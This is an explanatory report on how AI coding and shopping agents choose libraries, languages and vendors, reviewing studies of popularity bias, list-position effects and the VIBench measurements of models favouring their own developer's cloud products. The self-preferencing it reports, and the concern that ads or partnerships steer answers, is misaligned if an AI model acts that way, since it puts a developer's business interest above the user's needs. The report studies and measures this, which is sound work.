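# AI agents as gatekeepers over which software and vendors get used

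## How an AI agent comes to choose a supplier

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as installing a software package or placing an order, as well as answer questions. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Anysphere's Cursor, write and change software for a user, and in doing so choose many of the code libraries, databases and cloud services it depends on. Shopping agents choose products and sellers. The companies and open-source projects that offer these things are the agent's possible suppliers. As more people let agents choose, an agent can become a gatekeeper that suppliers must get past to reach customers. Researchers and competition authorities therefore ask whether agents choose on merit, or whether training data and the business interests of the company that trains the underlying model bias their choices.

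*Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) is a study by Armature, a company that sells growth services to makers of software tools. In its experiments another language model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, plays the user. The study opens with a typical case. A user with no software training has built a travel app that loses its entries between visits, and asks Claude Code to store them. Claude Code reads the app's code and about five minutes later recommends Neon, a company that hosts databases. Its reasons are that Neon has a free tier, installs easily and, unlike its rival Supabase, does not pause an app that gets little use. The user agrees, and Claude Code installs Neon. In a second session the user is a senior engineer who asks Cursor for a fully managed database with predictable costs, and Cursor also recommends Neon.

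### From the request to the installed product

How much the agent decides depends first on the request. Armature wrote its requests as four kinds of user might. The novice describes only a symptom, the junior engineer usually names the type of tool, the senior engineer adds requirements, and the engineer at a large company adds constraints such as compliance and procurement rules. In the travel app case, Claude Code itself added a free tier and easy installation as criteria, though the user had asked for neither. Different criteria might have led it to a different company.

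The wording of a request seems to have a limited effect on which tool an agent picks. *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, by Edwin Ong, reports on 2,430 runs of Claude Code by Amplifying, a firm that sells such benchmarks to toolmakers. When the same requirement was rephrased, Claude Code picked the same tool about 76% of the time. Ong takes this as a sign that training data drives the choice, but the result could also occur if the agent were picking the best tool for the job.

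Next the agent looks at the existing code. Anthropic uses Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text the model receives before the user's request, to instruct the model to follow a project's conventions and use its existing libraries. This gives a supplier already in the code a large advantage, and Armature discarded the sessions in which the existing code had already determined the choice. Ong points out that the instruction has nothing to apply to in an empty project, so the model relies on what it learned in training. Whatever an agent installs in a new project becomes part of the existing code the next time an agent works on it.

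The model then has to come up with candidates. Because it learned from a very large body of text and code, it more readily suggests a tool that appears often in public repositories, tutorials and forum answers than one few people have written about. Popularity bias means picking what is common in the training data more often than its fitness for the task warrants. Factors other than volume probably matter too. Among JavaScript libraries that connect a program to its database, Claude Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle in all 29 of Ong's cases and the older Prisma in none. Ong attributes this to what programmers have been writing about recently. The sample is small, and it can't separate the effect of recent text from that of later training, in which the developer takes a model that has learned from general text and trains it further on sample answers, ratings or tasks with a checkable result. If those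 examples use one supplier's product more than another's, the model may come to favor that product, and outsiders seldom see the examples.

An agent may write the code itself instead of choosing a supplier. This was the most common choice in 12 of the 20 categories that Ong tested.

Whether an agent searches the web or relies on what it learned in training depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, files and permissions. Armature found that Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions, while Cursor based its decision on the web in about two thirds. Claude Code searched in only about 30%, although it then read three times as many pages as Codex. Its rate rose to about 80% for sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code and a newer product category. A search engine's ranking can therefore influence one agent far more than another.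 Training can still affect the choice when an agent does search, because the agent may look only at suppliers it already knows. Nine in ten of Codex's queries used operators that, for example, confine the search to a single website, sometimes that of one supplier. If an agent searches only the documentation of the login service Auth0, it had Auth0 in mind before it searched.

Suppliers and model developers can also put material where the agent will encounter it. A connector gives an agent access to an outside service, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and a supplier whose connector is already in place takes less work to set up. A "skill" is a file of instructions that the agent reads while it works. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, publishes one with more than 40 rules for React, a library for building web pages. In the user's own project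 file, a single line naming a library may end the search. OpenAI's guide to its GPT-5 model suggests particular libraries for web projects, and Ong expects programmers to copy such lists into templates and posts that later become training data. *Agentic Infrastructure*, a page on Anthropic's website, presents Vercel's hosting and a way to plug it into Claude. The page is a supplier catalogue entry and possibly a sign of a commercial relationship. The machine on which the agent runs may also affect the choice. Codex's cloud environment comes with TypeScript and several database clients installed, and has no network access while code runs. Ong expects this to nudge the agent towards what is already installed but has not tested it.

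The agent compares candidates using the information it gathered in earlier steps, including text that suppliers wrote about themselves. An option's position in a list or on a page may also, by itself, change its chance of being chosen. This is called a position effect. Where it exists, a supplier may be able to increase its chance of being chosen by paying for a better position.

Action and approval come last. Armature had its agents recommend a solution first, and a simulated user then accepted the top suggestion or told the agent to choose the best one and install it. When Armature instead asked for an implementation straight away and allowed no questions, the agents tended to build everything in-house because they could not ask permission to bring in an outside company. With the approval step, agents also chose market leaders and the large cloud platforms' own services less often. For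 file storage, they began to choose Cloudflare R2 in sessions where they had always used Amazon S3, although the approval rule favoured neither vendor. The simulated user never rejected a recommendation, so the experiment does not show how often a real person would.

### The same steps in shopping

A shopping agent follows much the same sequence. According to *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, an agent forms its answer from its model and training data, instruction files written by its publisher, and web searches or data from commercial partners. The user's request and earlier conversations supply the context. Those earlier conversations narrow the choice before the agent starts comparing options, roughly as existing code does for a coding agent.

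The two kinds of agent differ most at the end of the sequence. When the authority published its opinion on 17 July 2026, agents available to the general public in France could not add a product to a shop's basket, use the customer's bank details unaided or confirm a purchase. They recommended products and sent shoppers to the merchant's website. Shoppers' caution also slows automatic buying. In a survey by the French e-commerce federation Fevad, which the authority cites, 57% named the wish to keep full control as an obstacle to buying through an agent, and 46% named payment security. Some of the companies that responded to the authority's consultation expect agents to handle cheap, routine purchases from start to finish first. Until then, shoppers approve each purchase, but usually from a shortlist the agent drew up.

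Money can play a more open role in shopping than in coding. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it was starting to test advertisements in ChatGPT for adult users in the United States on its free and Go plans. OpenAI says a separate system displays the advertisements and they do not affect the answers, and another agent publisher gave the authority a similar assurance about its own product. The authority did not reach the same finding for partnerships other than advertising. It also warns of self-preferencing, in which an intermediary favours its own products over rivals' in what it shows or picks, and of agents giving priority to their publishers' business partners. In one advertising format still under test, a user who clicks on an advertisement starts a conversation with the advertiser and may mistake what follows for the agent's own advice. Perplexity, by contrast, dropped its advertising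 tests early in 2026, and Anthropic said in February that it meant to keep Claude free of advertisements.

### Merit, popularity and commercial ties

When Claude Code picked a payment company in Ong's runs, it chose Stripe 91% of the time. Merit, popularity or a commercial tie could each explain such a high share, so the share alone doesn't show which is responsible. Stripe may simply suit most of the tasks. It may also appear so often in Claude's training data that Claude seldom considers a rival. Or Anthropic may stand to gain from the pick through ownership, investment, payment or some other contract. Ong knew of no explicit partnership behind Stripe's share, which is evidence against a commercial tie, though not conclusive, and doesn't help separate merit from popularity.

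Vercel was Claude Code's first choice in all 86 of the picks Ong recorded for hosting JavaScript projects. Vercel appears on Anthropic's website, but Anthropic has much stronger ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, all three supply Anthropic with computing power and sell access to its models on their cloud platforms. A supplier can dominate without a known tie to the agent's developer, and even a strong tie may have no visible effect on the picks.

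Merit and popularity are also hard to distinguish in principle. A model tends to write better code for tools it has seen often, so a popular tool may be the safer choice for an agent even if a skilled programmer would do better with another. Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, has said that his team chose the product's own components partly because the model was already good at using them. Ong describes a loop in which agents recommend a common tool, more programmers adopt it, and their code becomes training data for the next model. Each step is plausible, but Ong has not measured the loop as a whole. If it operates, a tool's popularity makes later models better at using it, so a new tool has to overcome both the older tool's popularity and the models' greater skill with it.

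The word "bias" therefore means little until one says what the picks depart from. To detect popularity bias, a tester needs tasks whose requirements favour a less common tool, and can then count how often the agent picks the common one anyway. A position effect calls for the same options in a different order. For commercial ties the usual comparison is with a control model, one with no known tie to any supplier in the test. Vertical integration bias is then the extra rate at which a model picks its own developer's products:

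*vertical integration bias = rate at which the developer's own model picks the product − rate at which control models pick it*

In a hypothetical example, if Google's Gemini picked Google Cloud in 30% of a set of tasks and the control models picked it in 20%, the bias would be ten percentage points. The subtraction removes whatever the models have in common, so if every model had learned from the same public code to overrate the same database, the measured bias would be zero even though the picks were poor. A positive result would not prove that anyone at Google intended it, since a company's model may have been trained on more of that company's documentation.

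Comparing agents' choices with those of human programmers helps assess whether agents will shift the market. The comparison is less useful for judging the merit of agents' choices, because people also follow fashion and advertising.

### How much agents decide in late 2026

The best-known figure for coding comes from Vercel's April 2026 company post *Agentic Infrastructure*, which reported that coding agents initiated over 30% of deployments (published versions of a website or application) on its platform. Claude Code accounted for 75% of those agent-initiated deployments. By 17 June, Vercel put the agents' share at more than half, up from under 3% six months earlier, and in September it again reported a share above 50%. These are one company's figures about its own customers. They also measure activity more than choice, because an agent that publishes a new version of a site already on Vercel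 has not selected a host.

LangPop's *Which AI coding tools are actually used?* (2026) estimates that Claude Code signed about 4.1 million public commits, or saved changes to code, in the week to 1 August 2026, up from about 130,000 in the same week a year earlier. The estimate relies on a search tool that returns only approximate totals, and LangPop can count only agents that sign their work.

For AI agents in general, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May 2026, according to a figure from the research firm Sensor Tower cited by the Autorité de la concurrence. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* breaks this down into 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. Sensor Tower measures share by active users, according to Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI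 Market Fragments* (2026), so these figures cover people using the assistants for any purpose. They are a poor guide to coding, where Claude's position on Vercel is far stronger than in these overall figures.

The Autorité reported in July 2026 that agents directly sent under 5% of the traffic to French merchants' websites. Some of the companies it consulted estimated that the share could approach 25% by 2030. These figures exclude shoppers who read an agent's recommendation and then go to the shop's website on their own.

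## Controlled tests of coding models: do they favour what is already popular?

Researchers test for popularity bias by giving a model a programming task without naming a library or language, then comparing its choice with some standard of what the task needed. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this kind. It covered eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the downloadable models Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM. All of these are old by late 2026. Each answered single prompts, with no project files to read and no web search.

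### Popular libraries, and Python by default

The library test used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with reference solutions. The researchers left out any task whose description named a library used in its reference solution. They told the models to use at least one library that does not come with Python, and collected three answers per task. Looser wordings of that instruction gave similar results.

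All eight models relied most on the same three libraries, NumPy (for calculation), pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts). NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. This may not be overuse, because a reference solution is only one workable answer, and a program that uses pandas has NumPy installed anyway. Twist and colleagues point out that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, although Python has thousands in wide use. That range was about normal for these tasks, since the reference solutions used only 34.

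The researchers then looked for newer libraries that the models had passed over. They used growth in GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, as a rough measure of rising popularity. The models used pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a library from 2020 that does similar work and gains stars twice as fast. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer, faster-growing FastAPI in 9%, but the models differed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose FastAPI more often than Flask, by 48% to 39%. Stars measure attention, and a fast-growing library may still be the wrong one for a given task.

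The evidence on programming languages is stronger, because the tasks had a clearer standard for judging the models' choices. Twist and colleagues gave eight models descriptions of five projects, including a low-latency trading platform and a library for running tasks in parallel, in which speed or control over memory favours compiled languages such as C++ and Rust. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in eight. No model used Rust. One could object that the prompt asked for "the initial code", and that Python is a reasonable language for a first draft.

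The researchers also asked the same models to list the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model mostly used in only seven of the 40 combinations. The models tended to rank Python low or leave it out, and then wrote in Python. Their stated rankings therefore do not explain their choices. Python may still have been a reasonable choice if the models write it better than they write C++.

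For libraries, the models' rankings agreed with their use to a statistically significant degree in nine of 40 combinations. This result is less telling because nearly every answer to the database project used the same library, SQLAlchemy, which left almost no ranking to compare.

### Why the familiar choice can be rational

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training data. If thousands of files that handle tables begin by importing pandas, the model gives that line a high probability when a user asks for code to handle a table. From the same files it learns the names of pandas functions, the order of their arguments and the usual fixes for errors. Frequency in the training data therefore makes the model more likely both to pick pandas and to write pandas code that runs.

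Later training may strengthen a model's tendency to favour popular libraries. When a developer rewards a model for code that passes tests, the model earns more reward for using libraries it already handles well, because that code passes more often. Twist and colleagues list this stage as one possible cause but did not test it.

The library that suits a coding agent can differ from the one that suits its user. Suppose a model's code works on 80% of attempts with an established library and on 40% with a newer one. If the attempts are independent, the agent needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average with the established library and 1/0.4 = 2.5 with the newer one. An agent that has to deliver working code quickly does better with the established library. But the user waits for the extra attempts only once and uses the software every day, so a newer library that runs twice as fast could easily be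 better for them.

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' success varies between programming languages. It tested five models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Turbo) on 3,011 exercises in each of nine languages. The exercises came from LeetCode, a website that checks submitted programs automatically. The table gives the percentage of exercises that three of the models solved at the first attempt in six of the languages.

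| Language | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8 | 67.9 | 42.0 |
| Java | 79.4 | 68.6 | 45.5 |
| Go | 76.8 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| Rust | 71.2 | 51.8 | 24.0 |
| Erlang | 24.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Racket | 20.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

The models' performance collapsed in Erlang and Racket, which few people use. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, was only nine percentage points worse in Rust than in Python, so a lack of skill would not explain why a model of that quality avoided Rust. The gap between common and rare languages was wider on harder exercises. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of the easy exercises in Python and 49% in Erlang, but only 59% and 5% of the hard ones. For the other four models, most failures in Erlang and Racket were programs that would not compile, which suggests a weak grasp of the languages. Some of the gap may also come from memorisation, since people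 have probably published far more LeetCode solutions in Python than in Racket.

Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on frameworks, the ready-made code that programmers build applications on. Three coding tools, running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, tried to build 17 small applications with each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter helped only by pasting error messages back into the chat. Well-known combinations such as React with Express usually worked within three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI, and SolidJS with Actix, often took more than five attempts or never worked. A model that picks Flask over FastAPI may therefore be avoiding a real risk of failure, although Svelte, rather than FastAPI, could equally have caused the trouble in this test.

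In further tasks, such as building a chat server, the researchers report one or two rounds of correction for mainstream technologies and five to ten for niche ones. These figures are hard to use because the results section labels the mainstream option A and the niche option C, while the printed prompt for one task has Rust as option A and Python as option C.

Gu and colleagues also write that the models favoured Python and JavaScript even where Go or Rust would have suited the task better. Their experiment cannot show this, because every prompt specified the language or framework. It measured only how well the models worked with the technology they were given.

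Newer agents have narrowed the gap in success between programming languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Each model worked as an agent that could run the tests and revise its program. The success rate hardly changed with the language, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml. However, for the same problem, the agents produced between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) in OCaml as in Python. Qwen typically reached its first correct program in one step in Python and six in OCaml. Some agents wrote a Python version first and then translated it.

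For an agent that can test its own work, using an unfamiliar language thus mostly means extra effort. This weakens the case for always choosing the familiar option, because using 28% to 69% more tokens once matters little compared with running a slower program for years. However, contest problems are short and self-contained, and an unfamiliar library could cause more trouble in a large application than an unfamiliar language does in a contest problem.

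The amount of training data also cannot fully explain why models default to Python. Wu and colleagues note that The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, holds about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java and 12 gigabytes of Rust after duplicates are removed. If model developers' private collections are similar, frequency alone should lead models to pick Java about as often as Python. In the benchmark tests by Twist and colleagues, every model used Python in answers to at least 90% of tasks and Java in no more than about 10%. They suspect that model developers favour Python when they choose training data, or encourage it in later training.

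### The defence of popular libraries

A popular library has many users who find its faults and usually has people who fix them. It has documentation and years of answered questions, and the next programmer to work on the project probably knows it. Someone who can't judge a library may be well served by an agent that picks the most widely used one.

Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, provide some evidence that coding models favour popular software. They gave 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow to six models, including GPT-4 Turbo, o1-preview and DeepSeek V3. The typical external library in the answers was almost eight years old and had about 7,000 GitHub stars and more than 1,100 projects depending on it. Its median score on an index of quality and upkeep was 23 out of 30. About 91% of the licences were permissive, so companies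 could use the code with few conditions. The researchers could not match four of the 87 imported libraries to an installable package, mostly because Python packages sometimes have different names in code and in the installer.

These are sound choices by most standards, but it is unclear whether they were better than the alternatives, because the researchers did not score the libraries that the models did not choose. Some questions also named a library, which left the model little to decide.

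Popularity and quality tend to go together, so a test in which both vary cannot show which one led the model to choose an option. The library results of Twist and colleagues have this weakness, as does the survey by Latendresse and colleagues. To separate the two, a tester has to hold quality constant while varying how familiar the model is with an option.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closest to doing this in *BiasBusters*. They took 50 APIs (online services that programs can call) from a public marketplace and sorted them into ten groups of five. The services in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that any of the five could answer. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo,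 GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Qwen3 235B and ToolLLaMA.

If a model had no preference within a group, each service would get a fifth of the picks. The researchers measured the distance from that even split:

*δ = ½ × the sum, over the five services, of |service's share of picks − 1/5|*

δ is the fraction of picks that would have to move to make the split even. If one service gets 60% of the picks and the other four get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. If one service gets all the picks, δ is 0.8. The average δ over the ten groups ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek to 0.37 for Claude.

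The same formula measures the position effect when applied to list positions instead of services. The effect ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 to 0.50 for DeepSeek. Position mattered most in groups where the model had no clear favourite.

An uneven split is not necessarily bad for users. The researchers judged services equivalent based on what they offer to do, so services in the same group may still differ in speed, price or reliability. A person who found one good weather service and always used it would score 0.8. The measure reflects fairness to suppliers more than the quality of the result.

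Most of the models tended to prefer the same services, so a supplier that one model neglects would gain little if users switched to another model. Because models share these preferences, *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses control models to test whether a model prefers its own developer's services.

To find out what influenced the models' picks, Blankenstein and colleagues altered the text attached to each service. When they replaced the descriptions, including those of the inputs, with random characters, 45% of Gemini's picks shifted on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least chosen services shifted 34%. Changing only the names had smaller and less predictable effects. A close match between the description and the wording of the request predicted picks better than any other feature they measured. Older services had no significant advantage.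 All the features together explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's picks.

In this marketplace, what a supplier wrote about its service counted for more than its name. The models had probably seen little about most of these services in training, so the name could matter much more in a choice between Amazon's cloud and a start-up's.

Blankenstein and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity directly by giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. The model picked the service in 0.6% of cases before this training, 12.2% a third of the way through, and 12.8% at the end. The service and the requests stayed the same, so the increase came from exposure rather than quality. This is the clearest evidence that frequency in training data can cause a preference, although the service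 still fell short of the 20% that an even split would give it. The training text consisted of invented articles about the service, and the effect of millions of ordinary code files could be larger or smaller.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a related test outside programming, using multiple-choice questions in which all three wrong answers were more famous than the right one. In every family of models, correctness correlated negatively with the popularity of the chosen answer, at −0.76 to −0.95. This is weaker evidence of a preference for popular options than it appears, because any wrong choice was bound to be more famous than the right one, which makes a negative correlation almost automatic. A better test would compare error rates on these questions with error rates on questions whose wrong answers are obscure.

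### Newer agents, existing projects and web search

Current coding agents still default to Python. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code carried out research projects in several fields of computing. They wrote almost everything in Python and the rest as shell scripts. None produced a file in C, C++, Rust or Go, even for work on operating systems, where C or C++ would be more usual.

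Library preferences look less fixed. Ong recorded Claude Code switching from Prisma to the younger Drizzle, which is evidence against a simple preference for whatever has been around longest. In *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, Lulla and Zhang (2026) report that such shifts in Ong's data came with releases that introduced a new model, not with releases that changed only the harness. This suggests that the shifts come from training, but doesn't show which part of it. Lulla and Zhang have registered a plan for a controlled experiment with Claude Code and Codex. In one condition, they will tell the agent to use existing libraries without naming any, and record which ones it picks.

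Defaults also matter less once a project has code in it. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents on small matters of style, such as how to name the fields in a response, and not on libraries. When the existing code gave no guidance, the agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code, also in 359 of 360 runs.

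*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents had proposed to 1,832 public projects in four languages. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, a wide range that Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow one in earlier tests of models alone. But much of this variety must come from the projects, whose owners had already chosen most of the libraries. The agents added a new library in only 1.3% of the proposals. Those additions are better evidence of variety, since they covered 1,119 different libraries, though much of that variety came from a few proposals that set up whole new projects. The results suggest that tests in empty projects overstate how far popularity bias affects everyday work on established software. They provide little evidence about new projects, where the lasting choices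 get made.

Web search could weaken the effect by showing an agent tools that its training data barely covers. It could also make little difference, since agents do not always search and may look only for suppliers they already know. There is little direct evidence. TechStackups' *what happens when claude searches* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 52 requests for product recommendations, such as where to host a side project, once from memory and once with an instruction to search first. It concluded that searching made the answers worse for programmers more often than it improved them. This is one person's judgement of the quality of one model's answers, and it does not show how often searching led the model to a less common product.

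## Controlled tests of commercial ties: do models favour their own developer's products?

A commercial tie would push only one company's models, and only towards that company's products, whereas popularity bias tends to push all models towards the same suppliers. Testers can therefore look for the effect of a commercial tie by giving models from different developers the same tasks. Catal and colleagues built VIBench, a benchmark that measures this vertical integration bias, and published their results in May 2026.

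### How VIBench works

VIBench has 20 scenarios, each a common Python job that needs an outside service, such as storing files, transcribing speech, logging users in or passing messages between programs. Catal and colleagues chose jobs for which several companies document a comparable service. For file storage, the options include Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage, Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage and similar products from Alibaba and IBM. Each scenario contains four smaller tasks. In the messaging scenario, the model must publish one message, read one, set failed messages aside and publish a batch.

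Ten of the 13 models, two each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, have a tie to a supplier in the test. The other three, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, have no known tie to any of the suppliers and serve as controls.

OpenAI's commercial tie is to Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, so VIBench counts Azure and OpenAI's own services as one supplier. VIBench did not test any Claude model as an affiliated model, so the results do not cover Claude Code. Anthropic would also be hard to classify because it has ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

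A program identifies the supplier by searching the code for library names, web addresses and similar markers. If a piece of code uses two suppliers, each counts as half. Two of the researchers labelled 400 outputs by hand, and after some corrections the program's labels matched theirs on 398.

VIBench measures each affiliated model's bias as the share of the model's outputs that use its developer's products, minus the average share for those same products across the three controls. Suppose a model picks its developer's cloud in 60% of outputs, and the controls pick that cloud in 35%, 30% and 25%. The controls average 30%, so the bias is 30 percentage points. VIBench calculates this separately for each scenario and then averages the results.

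The control models only approximate what the tested model would have picked if its developer sold no cloud services. They also differ from one another. When writing single answers, Mistral Large 3 used Google in 34% of outputs, while Grok used it in 19%.

### Results for single answers

In the simpler half of the test, each model wrote code in one go, without tools. Each task was given in three forms: a plain instruction, a piece of code with gaps to fill, and an instruction followed by a list of suppliers with notes from their documentation. With five outputs per prompt, the total was 15,600. The table shows the bias in percentage points for these outputs and for agentic work, in which the model used tools to build a whole project.

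| Model | Developer | Single answers | Agentic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
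| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own developer in single answers, including at least one model from every developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, using Google's services in 47% of its outputs, against an average of 28% for the controls. Catal and colleagues recalculated this gap with every possible combination of the three controls. It was always positive but ranged from 13 to 28 percentage points, so its size is uncertain.

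Two models showed a statistically significant bias against their own developer's products. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon in 12% of its outputs and Google in 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google slightly less often than the controls did, although one of the seven combinations of controls would have shown a bias in Google's favour. The simple average bias across all ten models is only about three percentage points, which makes it hard to argue that a commercial tie reliably shifts a model's individual answers.

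Statistical significance is also a poor guide to commercial importance. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small picked IBM in 3.2% of its outputs, many times the controls' rate of about 0.2%, but it picked Google in 42%.

The near-zero figure for GPT-5.4 combines two opposite effects. When Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI and Azure separately, GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's services 3.6 points more than the controls did and Azure 3.2 points less. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft does not seem to have increased GPT-5.4's use of Azure.

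Catal and colleagues found no consistent benefit across models from listing the alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias fell from 31 points with the plain instruction to slightly below zero with the list, as if Google had merely been the first name to come up. But the list raised Nova Pro's bias from 5 points to 17 and Qwen3 Coder Flash's from zero to 9. The list mentioned Alibaba's cloud, a little-used supplier, and Alibaba's own model then picked it more readily than the controls did.

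Leaving a supplier off the list had a much larger effect. In a follow-up with four of the affiliated models, the share of outputs that used the model's own developer fell from 26% to under 1% when the list omitted that developer, even though the prompt allowed the models to go outside the list. Whoever writes such a list, whether a programmer, a harness maker or a supplier, may therefore influence the result more than the model's own leanings do.

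### Larger effects in agentic work

In the agentic half of the test, ten of the models used OpenCode, an open-source harness, to build projects of ten files each. Four files in each project matched the four tasks from the single-answer half, so the two halves are directly comparable.

All seven affiliated models in this half favoured their own developer. Their bias averaged 16.7 points, up from 5.4 points in single answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from below the controls to 16 points above them. The controls changed little. Their average use of Google rose from 28% to 32%, and their use of Amazon fell from 26% to 22%. Most of the increase in bias therefore comes from a change in the affiliated models' behaviour.

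The reason agentic work has this effect is unclear. A model asked to write ten files might use one supplier throughout because that is simpler, and its developer would be an obvious choice. To test this, Catal and colleagues asked three models to write the same ten files in a single response without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in 43% of the four matched files, compared with 79% when it worked as an agent. Nova Pro used Amazon in 23%, compared with 70% as an agent. For these two models, being given the full task at once was not enough to produce the effect. GPT-5.4 Mini changed much less, from 44% to 38%.

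Gemini 2.5 Flash already used Google in the first matched file in 76% of runs, so copying from one file to the next is not the main cause either.

The strongest results held up when the researchers replaced OpenCode with OpenAI's Agents SDK as the harness. Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a bias of 37 points and Nova Pro had a bias of 23, but the small biases of the IBM and Alibaba models disappeared. The harness's effect also depends on the wording. With a plain instruction, Nova Pro's bias was 51 points in OpenCode and 26 in the Agents SDK. In OpenCode, a list of alternatives reduced it to 11, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's agentic bias was still 39 with the same list.

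List position mattered about as much as ownership. Agents picked the model's own developer in 67% of the matched files when it was always listed first, and in 30% when it was always listed last. The main test rotated the order to keep this effect from distorting the comparison, but a real list has only one order, so the effect would not average out.

The VIBench prompts may exaggerate the bias because they leave out much of what guides a real choice. They mention no price, existing account or user preference, and they require the model to use an outside supplier, though agents often prefer to write the code themselves. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of product recommendations, found that models had a near-total preference for known brands when products were otherwise identical, but that this preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. If models treat software suppliers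 as they treat brands, a commercial tie would matter most where the options look alike to the agent. This still covers many cases, because the big cloud providers offer similar services and a user with no preference gives the agent no other basis for choosing.

### Carry-over into later files

An early choice of supplier can also spread through a project. The last four files of each VIBench project do jobs that don't depend on the supplier chosen earlier. In the messaging project, they summarise results, check text for unsafe content, translate text and store records. Catal and colleagues took the runs in which the first file used a product from the model's own developer and measured how far the last four files also used that developer's products.

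The figure was 90.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66% for Nova Pro, 59% for GPT-5.4 and 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 78% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but only nine of that model's runs qualified.

Staying with one supplier can be good engineering, because there is only one account, one bill and one set of permissions to manage. A fair test therefore compares each model with control models that had picked the same supplier for the first file of the same project. Where this comparison was possible, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google in 92% of later files and the controls did so in 45%, so about half of its tendency to stay also appears in models without a commercial tie. GPT-5.4 Mini, Nova Pro and GPT-5.4 stayed with the same supplier 30 to 47 percentage points more often than the controls, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly exceeded them.

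In a project for writing and searching logs, Nova Pro, DeepSeek and Grok all chose Amazon for the logging. Nova Pro also used Amazon to summarise incidents, translate messages, check their text and prepare them for search. DeepSeek split those four jobs among Microsoft or OpenAI, Google and independent suppliers, while Grok mostly used Microsoft or OpenAI.

In a further experiment, the researchers made the first choice themselves, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nova Pro a finished first file that used services from Google, from Amazon, or from Microsoft and OpenAI. The models' later files kept the supplied choice in 78% of cases when it was the model's own developer and in 50% when it was a competitor. Three quarters of the departures from the supplied choice went to the model's own developer. Each model belongs to a different company and was tested with all three suppliers, so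 the general popularity of any one cloud should roughly cancel out. This makes the result harder to explain by product merit than the simple carry-over figures are.

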